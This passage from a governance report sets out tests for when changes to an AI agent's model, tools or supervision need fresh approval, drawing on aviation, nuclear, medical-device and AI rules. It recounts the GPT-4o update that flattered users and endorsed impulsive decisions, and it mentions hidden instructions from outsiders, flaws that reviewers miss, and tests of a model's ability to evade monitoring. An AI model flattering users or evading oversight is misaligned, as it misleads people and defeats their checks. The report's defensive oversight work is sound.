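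The rulemaking committee reported in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) that this definition was hard to apply consistently, especially to changes that the tables don't list. It also reported a perception that the criterion served as a "wild card" for calling changes significant. In its 2024 report, the committee had proposed that assumptions fail if the change brings new types of hazard, or if the manufacturer can't reuse or extrapolate its original way of showing compliance. The international authorities called that version ambiguous and potentially too restrictive.

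The 2026 proposal defines the assumptions as the conditions under which the manufacturer showed that its product met the rules. They include the operating environment, the system's architecture and behaviour, and its intended uses. The assumptions fail when a change adds or alters hazards so much that the manufacturer can't show compliance the way it originally did, perhaps because it needs new kinds of test. The committee's examples include flying in icing conditions for the first time, reducing the minimum flight crew, and moving from crewed to autonomous or unmanned operation.

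The criterion can catch changes such as the move to autonomous operation. Removing the pilot need not alter the wings, engines or maximum weight, but much of the original case for safety probably relied on someone who could see other aircraft, smell smoke and take over when the autopilot disconnected. A test of how quickly pilots respond to a warning light is not evidence about the safety of an aircraft without a pilot. An AI agent undergoes a similar change when the person who used to check its actions stops doing so.

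The proposed wording has a clear advantage over the current one, since people can list conditions and later check whether they still hold. But it is narrower than the committee's 2024 version, in which a new type of hazard was enough by itself to make a change significant. Suppose a company moves a payment agent from test accounts to real ones. The hazard is far greater, but staff could run the same tests as before, so the assumptions might still hold under the 2026 wording. Most of the committee's members come from industry and have an interest in fewer changes being classed as significant. The FAA has not adopted the proposal.

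For an AI mandate, it is safer to treat a change as major whenever a recorded assumption stops being true. The approvers can then reasonably decide how much work to ask for based on whether the old evidence can be reused.

### Nuclear plants: questions that require a prediction

The operator of a US nuclear plant can make some changes on its own authority but needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend its licence for others. Section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations separates the two. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, current to July 2026, the operator must seek an amendment if the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria, which compare it with the plant's safety analysis:

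- Four apply if the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction.
- Two apply if it could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result.
- One applies if it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
- The last applies if it departs from a method of evaluation that the safety analysis used.

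The last criterion is worth copying, because an operator could otherwise hide a danger by changing how it calculates that danger. An AI team could do the same by replacing the tests on which its agent's approval depends. The record-keeping is useful too. An operator that decides a change needs no amendment must write down why and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

Before 1999, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which on a literal reading covers any increase. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) replaced this wording with the current criteria. It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" for changes that needed approval, because people confused whether a change was safe with whether the NRC had to review it. The same confusion could easily arise with AI systems. An engineer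 who is sure that a change is safe will be reluctant to give it an alarming label, so calling a change "major" should mean only that several people must approve it.

The best-known failure of section 50.59 happened at the San Onofre plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the plant's steam generators without a licence amendment. According to Utility Dive, the rule allows this for like-for-like replacements, and the NRC and the company said it also allowed replacements of "similar design". World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that NRC inspectors missed the design changes in 2009. One generator leaked in 2012, and others were found to be wearing out early, which the NRC blamed on vibration caused by the design changes. In 2013, the company decided to close the plant.

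The NRC's inspector general later found "no assurance" that the agency had been right to conclude no amendment was necessary, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. A former NRC official told the investigators that an amendment review might have revealed the flaw. The review might also have missed the flaw, as the inspectors did. In *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015), the NRC described clearer guidance and more staff training as part of its response.

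The case shows a problem with asking about effects. To say whether a change will make a malfunction more likely, someone has to predict what the change will do, which is much of what the review is for. An engineer who doesn't foresee the vibration will honestly answer "no". Questions of fact take less foresight to answer. "Does the new part differ in design from the old one?" would have been easy to answer at San Onofre, though asking it would also have sent many harmless replacements to review.

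In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use numerical estimates, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase in risk is no more than minimal. Operators could also switch to some new methods of analysis without prior approval if they have an approved programme for checking their models. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency was aiming for a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The older criteria were apparently still in force on 28 October, when Hale (2026) noted in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order behind the proposal.

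AI teams can't yet follow this example. A nuclear operator has decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but an organisation that gives its agent access to a new database has nothing comparable.

### Medical devices: approving a change before anyone makes it

Many medical devices reach the US market after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them equivalent to an existing product. The manufacturer must normally make a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly alters the device's intended use. This is awkward for AI devices, because manufacturers often want to retrain them. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

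FDA guidance divides such a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For a hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from additional brands of scanner. The test protocol would specify which scans to use and what share of strokes the new version must detect. The risk assessment would cover the danger that the program improves on the new scanners but gets worse on the old ones. The plan wouldn't permit the release of a retrained version that missed the detection target. It also wouldn't cover a version that recommends treatment, because that would be a new intended use.

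This improves on the practice of IT departments, which pre-approve changes mainly because they have gone well before. The regulator agrees to a pass mark before anyone knows the result, so the manufacturer can't choose a convenient one later. The manufacturer generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself. A mandate's list of pre-approved changes needs the same protection, because otherwise the team that runs the agent could add any change it wanted.

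The approach is spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how other agencies can adopt these plans. Generative AI is harder to cover with such a plan because a system that writes free text can do many more things than one that labels scans. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on generative AI devices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency's paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Approvers could use the same two measures to decide which changes belong on a pre-approved list. Adding new reference documents may be suitable for the list if the agent uses them to draft internal notes, but is a poor candidate if it uses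 them to make payments without confirmation.

### "Substantial modification" in two AI laws

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance. A change to the intended purpose for which the system was assessed also counts. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment are not substantial. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

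The definition therefore combines a plan for expected changes with a test for failed assumptions, and it depends heavily on how precisely the provider has described the system's purpose. That may work for a program that ranks job applications. But if an office agent's stated purpose is "assisting staff with their work", hardly any new power would change that purpose, and the agent could go from drafting invoices to paying them without meeting the definition. A mandate should base its test on the effects the system is permitted to have and treat a change of purpose as an additional reason for review.

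California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification qualifies.

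This lets the definition keep up with the technology, and outsiders can read and criticise it. But a developer that dislikes writing reports has a reason to define the phrase narrowly. The arrangement is more tolerable in SB 53, where the consequence is a published report, than in a rule that decides who must consent. Inside an organisation, the approvers should adopt the definition themselves.

### Comparing the five wordings

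The ratings in the table are judgements based on the rules above.

| Wording | Ease of use | Ways around it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default to major | Easy, but it can send too much to the approvers | Arguing that an effect is negligible | Well |
| List of examples | Very easy for listed cases, hard for others | Describing a change so that it resembles a harmless entry | Badly |
| Screening questions | Easy for facts, hard for predictions | Predicting that nothing will go wrong | Well, if they don't name particular products |
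| Numerical limit | Very easy | Staying just below the limit, or choosing a flattering measure | Badly |
| Failed assumption | Easy only if someone wrote the assumptions down precisely | Recording them vaguely or leaving out awkward ones | Fairly well |

Numerical limits save argument, and the aviation committee considered them closely. Its 2024 report concludes that a single threshold for thrust or weight, though simpler and perhaps more consistent, is a poor measure of how much the manufacturer must prove again and could discourage safety improvements that happen to cross it. The international authorities also saw a fairness problem, because some designs leave more room for growth than others. A manufacturer whose design has more room might cross the threshold after modest alterations, while another would have to redesign much of the aircraft to reach it.

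Both groups preferred to combine several measures. One of the committee's examples of a substantial change is a helicopter with a 40% increase in maximum take-off weight, a different number of main rotor blades and a switch to integrated electronics. The existing regulations also contain a numerical limit. Most aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds can keep to their original rules when modified, but the FAA can require newer ones if it finds the change significant in some area.

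For an AI agent, numbers are most useful for setting the ceiling. A limit of $1,000 per payment caps the loss from each mistake, and software can enforce it. But the limit would not show that the agent has begun paying a new kind of recipient, or that nobody checks the payments any more.

### A draft test for an AI mandate

The default in the draft below covers any case the drafters overlooked, and the draft uses questions of fact wherever possible. It assumes the approvers have set a ceiling and listed both the pre-approved changes, with their pass marks, and the assumptions behind their approval.

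1. Group all changes that serve the same purpose or depend on each other. Count everything that the group adds to the mandate, and do not offset it against what the group removes.
2. The group is a major change if the answer to any of these questions is "yes" or "not sure":
   - Could the agent do something that the ceiling excludes?
   - Would any recorded assumption stop being true?
   - Would the change remove, replace or loosen the ceiling, the assumptions, the pre-approved list, this test, or any check or log on which the approval depends?
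3. If every answer is "no", the group is a minor change, provided that each part of it narrows the mandate, affects nothing on which the mandate or its approval depends, or is on the pre-approved list and has passed the checks there.
4. Every other change is major.
5. If a major change leaves little of the evidence behind the last approval usable, the approvers order a full review.

Writing the assumptions takes most of the work. An assumption such as "Supervision is adequate" is useless because nobody can tell when it stops being true. For the coding agent described earlier, the approvers might record that only employees can write text that the agent reads, that no engineer reviews more than five of its proposals a day, and that it cannot reach the live service. For each assumption, they should name the person most likely to know when it fails, since the change that breaks it may come from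 a department that has never heard of the agent.

A good way to find the assumptions is to ask each approver, before the vote, what would change their mind if it turned out to be false. The approvers will still miss some. The default helps only when somebody proposes a change, so an unrecorded assumption can fail without anyone noticing until the next full review.

### Three hard cases

Twelve engineers share the review of the coding agent's 30 daily proposals, an average of 2.5 each. The company then moves eight of them to other work. This change is major because the remaining four now average 7.5 proposals a day each, which breaks the assumption that nobody reviews more than five. A smaller minimum flight crew is on the aviation committee's list for much the same reason. The change is major even though the mandate looks narrower, with fewer people allowed to use the agent and an engineer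 still reviewing every proposal. The company can avoid the referral by cutting the agent's limit to 20 proposals a day and sharing them equally. The assumption then holds, and every part of the change narrows the mandate.

**An equivalent tool.** The company replaces its issue tracker with a rival product that staff describe as like-for-like. The new tracker also lets customers report problems directly, so strangers can now put text, including hidden instructions, in front of the agent. An engineer who has never considered hidden instructions would say no if asked whether the switch makes misuse more likely. But the same engineer would check the settings and say yes if asked whether anyone except employees can write text that the agent reads, and that answer makes the change major. The company could turn off customer reports before switching, but the change would still go to the approvers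 unless they had pre-approved replacing one tracker with another, because the mandate names the tool and its version. That referral may well be unnecessary, which is a drawback of treating changes as major by default.

A pass mark can measure the wrong thing. For example, a customer support agent can issue refunds of up to $50, under a ceiling of $200. The pre-approved list allows the limit to rise to $150 once the agent has issued 1,000 refunds and fewer than 1% of them have led to complaints. The agent reaches 1,000 refunds with six complaints. No recorded assumption has failed, so the increase counts as a minor change under the test.

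But customers seldom complain about money they shouldn't have received. Suppose an auditor checks 200 of the refunds at random and finds that 14 (7%) were unjustified. If the agent issues 100 refunds a day and that rate continues, the most it could lose to unjustified refunds rises from $350 to $1,050 a day. The staff applied the test correctly, but the approvers chose the wrong pass mark. The ceiling still limits the loss to $1,400 a day at the same rate. Replacing the complaint count with a random audit would fix the pass mark, but the approvers would have to agree to it because it would change the pre-approved list.

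## When a more capable or retrained model counts as an expansion

A company can replace the model behind its agent without changing any permissions. Suppose the coding agent keeps its repository, tools, reviewers and limit of 30 proposals a day, but moves to a newer model from the same provider. Under the draft test this is a major change by default, because the approval depended on the old model. But providers release new versions often, so the approvers need to decide which model changes to clear in advance. To do that, they need a way to tell a routine update from one that gives the agent more power.

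### Why the same permissions can allow more

Under the set definition given earlier, the new model does not expand the mandate, because Allow(M) contains the same actions as before. But many outcomes require a combination of actions. Let Reach(M, m) be the set of outcomes that model m could plausibly bring about using only the actions that mandate M permits. A stronger model can make Reach(M, m) larger.

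This growth can be sudden. Suppose a harmful outcome takes ten permitted steps in a row, and the old model succeeds at each step 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all ten about 0.6% of the time. A new model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes all ten about 60% of the time. Approvers who reasonably dismissed the danger with the old model would now have to take it seriously.

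The evidence behind the approval is also about the old model. Suppose that model made 3,000 proposals and none caused serious harm. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit on its rate of serious harm, with 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of proposals, or 0.1%. If the new model's first 30 proposals also cause no serious harm, its upper limit is 10%. Some of the old record may apply to the new model if the provider trained both in similar ways, but the company can't easily work out how much.

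### Whether a firm ceiling makes capability irrelevant

Someone who trusts the ceiling could answer that none of this matters, because the approvers were supposed to judge the ceiling as if the agent would use all of it. If they did, a stronger model can do only what they already accepted, and Zhang and Zhang's theorem holds whichever model is running.

For some mandates, a more capable model doesn't count as an expansion. If a customer support agent can issue refunds of up to $50 and no more than 100 a day, it can refund at most $5,000 a day, however capable the model is.

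But most ceilings are coarse. "Propose changes for review" covers both a sound repair and one with a hidden flaw. Suppose engineers catch 90% of the flaws in the old model's proposals but only 60% of the subtler ones in the new model's. They now miss 40% instead of 10%, even though the mandate still requires an engineer to review every proposal. Permission to email customers also covers both a clumsy reminder and a very persuasive one. Approvers can't list every use of a broad permission, and they probably picture the system they have seen.

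For each permitted effect, the approvers should ask what limits the damage. If the limit is a number that software enforces, the model's capability matters little. If the limit depends on a person noticing something wrong, or on the agent being unable to work something out, a stronger model weakens it. The approvers should record that dependence as an assumption, such as "our engineers can understand the code that the agent writes".

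### Measuring how much a model has changed

The approvers could use any of six measures to decide when a new model needs their attention. The thresholds in the table are only illustrations.

| Measure | Example of a trigger | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer used four times as much computation | The developer |
| Benchmark scores | The model scores ten points higher on a chosen test | Anyone who can run the test |
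| Time horizon | The model can complete tasks twice as long | An evaluator with suitable tasks and human timings |
| Perplexity | The model's prediction error falls by 0.02 | The developer |
| Elapsed time | Six months have passed since the last review | Anyone |
| Judgement of risk | An assessor finds the model significantly more dangerous | People who can see the evidence |

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is an attractive measure because developers can count it before they know what the model can do. SB 53 uses it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. But in December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*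 (2026), a Chinese technology report. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the legal threshold to 10^25. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosed figures include the computation for later stages of training, so omitting those stages doesn't explain the low numbers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. A customer can run one without the developer's help and can choose tasks that resemble the agent's work. The scores can help show which of two models is better, but they are harder to use for deciding how large a change is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those of a temperature scale. One more point might mean nothing on one part of a benchmark's scale and a dangerous new skill on another. A rule such as "ten points is major" therefore has no firm basis unless someone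 has checked what ten points means for the agent's task.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer tasks, most of which involve software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

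The exact number of hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A trigger set at "24 hours" would therefore be sensitive to this kind of error. One set at "twice the horizon of the model we approved" should be less sensitive, because an error that affects both models equally cancels out.

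A time horizon is also weak evidence of how well a model does work that software can't mark automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, found that the acceleration it measured was mostly in programming and mathematics. A company could reasonably use the time horizon to assess its coding agent, but it would need a test of negotiation for an agent that negotiates with suppliers.

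### How much can change between scheduled reviews

A review date needs no measurement at all, which is its main advantage. But how much a model can improve before that date depends on the pace of progress. If horizons double every d months, then over t months they grow by a factor of

2^(t/d).

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which gives these figures:

| Time between reviews | Growth in time horizon |
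|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold |

A six-month review interval that sounds cautious could therefore separate a model that handles eight-hour tasks from one that handles 25-hour tasks. An organisation that wanted to allow at most a 1.5-fold rise between reviews would have to review about every two months. The right interval also keeps changing with the doubling time. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, six months would cover a 5.3-fold rise.

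Such a fall is quite possible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

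These figures describe the best public models, and a company's agent doesn't keep pace with them while its model stays the same. Its capability jumps when somebody switches models, perhaps by several doublings if the company has skipped a few versions. The switch should therefore prompt the check. A review date is a useful backstop, for example when a provider updates a model without making the change obvious.

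Frequent reviews can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic's original policy called for a comprehensive assessment of its models at least every three months. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. At the current doubling time, that extension would raise the growth between assessments from 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold.

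### The proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure based on the training process. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. In later training, much of it reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as intended.

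Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first correct token, p₂ to the second and so on up to the Nth, its loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better.

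OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use this number to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The post disclosed OpenAI's own results. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

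On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, based a proposal on this. AI developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

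Altman and Brockman want to limit capability itself because, they wrote, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Their argument is the reply about coarse ceilings applied on a much larger scale, since people can't set reliable limits on actions they can't understand.

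Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects gains from better pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations misses.

Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and released Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

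The most important is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
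| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Step-by-step reasoning before an answer doesn't lower perplexity, so a company could make its agent more capable by giving it more time to reason without changing its perplexity.

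According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Kaplan also argued that a developer could avoid the limit with almost no downside by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

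Kaplan's figures seem to rule out using perplexity alone to sort model changes. Kaplan does accept that a low loss usually indicates at least a certain level of capability. A large fall in loss would therefore be a good reason to send a new model to the approvers, but an unchanged loss would not justify skipping them.

Most organisations couldn't apply even this rule, because they buy their models and see only what the developer publishes. They can't compare suppliers either, since each developer measures loss on its own data. OpenAI, for example, measured it on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

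Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For a company's agent, the evasion test is the most useful because it gives direct evidence of whether the supervision described in the mandate still works.

### What existing rules set off

Three leading developers used numerical tests but later moved to judgement. The older tests relied on "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The table gives abridged wording for the later tests.

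| Developer | Earlier numerical test | Later test | What the later test sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements | The model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed (July 2026) | A published analysis of the model's risks |
| OpenAI | More than twofold growth in effective compute (2023) | The deployment might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses (April 2025) | Capability tests and an internal review |
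| Google DeepMind | Sixfold growth in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | A later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (September 2025) | A further risk assessment |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the test in the table when the company releases a model to the public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, dangerous behaviour by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For models that Anthropic uses only internally, the test is based on risk rather than capability. If the company determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

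None of these tests by itself requires several people to approve a new model. Anthropic's test produces a document, although the company's chief executive and a designated safety officer separately approve its regular risk reports. OpenAI's April 2025 framework comes closer, because an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides. An organisation that copies one of these tests still has to add a rule that several approvers must agree.

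Replacing numerical thresholds with "significantly more capable" left the decision to the company that wants to release the model, whereas anyone with the data could have checked whether effective compute had grown fourfold. The new wording is also hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the wording of its research threshold in April and again in July, partly to clarify what "double the rate of progress" meant.

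Anthropic's response to this uncertainty is worth copying. It had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The draft test for a mandate similarly treats "not sure" as a reason to involve the approvers.

Developers of the most advanced AI models can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.2, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they define, for example by time, training compute, user access or affordances. They also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again when certain conditions in Measure 7.6 arise.

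A developer's Model Report explains to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. This includes a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, whether through further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

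This test checks whether assumptions have failed. It suits a mandate better than the three in the table because it doesn't depend on the model becoming more capable. A model's "propensities", the ways it tends to behave, can change while its abilities stay the same. But the code, too, leads to an assessment and a report, and the developer judges whether its own justification still holds.

### When behaviour changes but capability does not

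On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI had treated the release as one of a series of improvements to an existing model. It explained on 2 May 2025 that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected it to be fairly subtle. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

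OpenAI released the new version because automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

OpenAI then said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each release and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block the release, even if the metrics looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users opt in to an early trial, and announce even subtle updates.

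A capability trigger would probably not have applied to this change, because the new version of GPT-4o was not much more capable than the old one. The same kind of shift could matter a great deal in an agent with authority. In the earlier refund example, 7% of the support agent's refunds were unjustified. If a more sycophantic version raises that share to 20%, the possible loss rises from $350 to $1,000 a day, even though no permission or benchmark score has changed.

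A company can look for such shifts by giving the old and new versions the same recorded requests, with the agent's tools disconnected, and comparing their decisions. The set should include many requests that the agent ought to refuse, since an overly agreeable model will handle ordinary requests well. If the old version wrongly grants 10 of 200 such requests and the new one grants 30, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. A rise from 10 to 14 could easily be chance, so a test of this size will catch only large shifts.

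The replay must happen before the switch. Some providers offer a model name that always points to the latest version, so an agent that uses that name can change models suddenly. The mandate should name an exact version, and the agent's software should block any other. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so the company should also start testing a replacement well before it needs one.

### Clearing some model changes in advance

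The approvers could put a model change on the pre-approved list if it meets all these conditions:

1. The new model comes from the same provider, and the mandate will name its exact version.
2. Either enforced limits cap the worst damage the agent could do, whatever the model's skill, or the new model's capability is within a set margin of the model that the approvers last reviewed. The margin might be 1.5 times its time horizon, or a score on a test closer to the agent's work.
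3. The new version meets a pass mark on replayed cases, which the approvers choose before anyone sees the results.
4. The developer's published risk analysis reports no new danger relevant to the agent's work.

The same new model can then be a minor change for one agent and a major change for another. Suppose it has twice the time horizon of the model it replaces and passes every replay test. For a support agent that can only issue up to 100 $50 refunds a day, the switch is minor because enforced limits cap the damage. The coding agent depends on engineers to catch its flaws, and the new model exceeds the 1.5-fold margin, so the approvers must agree to the switch. They might first ask for a trial to check whether engineers can still find flaws planted in the new model's proposals.

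A setting that lets the same model reason for longer should have to meet the same conditions, because it can raise capability as much as a new version does. Retraining also counts as a change of model. If the company fine-tunes the coding agent's model on its own past repairs, no outside evaluator will have measured the result, and the developer's risk analysis will cover the version before fine-tuning. The company can run its own capability test and replay its cases, but it can't meet the fourth condition with an analysis of a different model, so the first fine-tuned version should go to the approvers.

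## New tools, data access and delegation

A company can also keep the same model and change what its agent can access or do, for example by connecting it to a calendar, giving it the customer database or letting it start other agents. Under the draft test, each of these is a major change unless the approvers have put that kind of change on the pre-approved list. They therefore need a way to decide which kinds belong on that list.

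Approvers need to know what an agent could do with a tool. They can't learn this by counting tools, because one tool that runs any command on a computer gives an agent more power than 20 that each search a different manual. Names are little better, since a "calendar" tool might only show free slots or might also cancel other people's meetings.

### Sorting by effect

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) divide agents' actions into six classes and argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. The last column of the table applies that principle to requests for new tools.

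| Class of action | Example | Treatment of a new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching internal manuals | Can be pre-approved, except for sensitive data or text that outsiders can write |
| Local changes that are easy to reverse | Editing a file that has a saved history | Can be pre-approved within named folders |
| Messages to outsiders | Emailing a customer | Major, unless the approvers have fixed the recipients and the kind of message |
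| Payments | Issuing a refund | Major, with an enforced limit |
| Acts in someone's name | Submitting a form as a manager | Major |
| Changes that are hard to undo | Deleting a database | Major |

Shi and DiFranzo consider it more useful to classify actions than to give each agent a single autonomy level, as some organisations do, because the same agent can do both trivial and consequential things. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) similarly grades tools, rating read-only tools as low risk and tools that send, delete, share, pay or update as medium or high.

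Many tools fit several classes. An email that accepts a contract on a manager's behalf goes to an outsider, is sent in someone else's name and is probably hard to undo, so the strictest of those classes should apply. The class depends on an action's consequences rather than on the command. An engineer can restore an old version of a file in seconds, but that won't retract a release that customers have already downloaded.

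Read access needs more care than its place at the top of the table suggests. An agent that can only read customer records can't alter them, but it could disclose them through another tool. If outsiders can write any of the text the agent reads, they can hide instructions in it. Before approving a new data source, the approvers should ask how sensitive the data is and who can write to it.

A supplier's documents may not show whether an action is reversible. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the agent used its tools, but only two clearly described how to recover from a bad action. One researcher classified the documents and the sample was not random, so the exact counts are unreliable. Still, an organisation should test for itself whether an action can be undone before classing it as reversible.

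### Six kinds of change that can make an approval out of date

New tools are one of several reasons to reconsider an approval. Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change, shown here with examples for the coding agent.

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | Its standing instructions change from "fix the failing test" to "fix anything that looks wrong" | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the approval allows for this kind of change |
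| Capability | It gets network access or a new password | Work out again what it can bring about |
| Delegation | It starts a sub-agent that runs on a different model | Give the sub-agent only the authority that its subtask needs |
| Task or phase | It moves from testing code to releasing it | Require an explicit step before the new phase |
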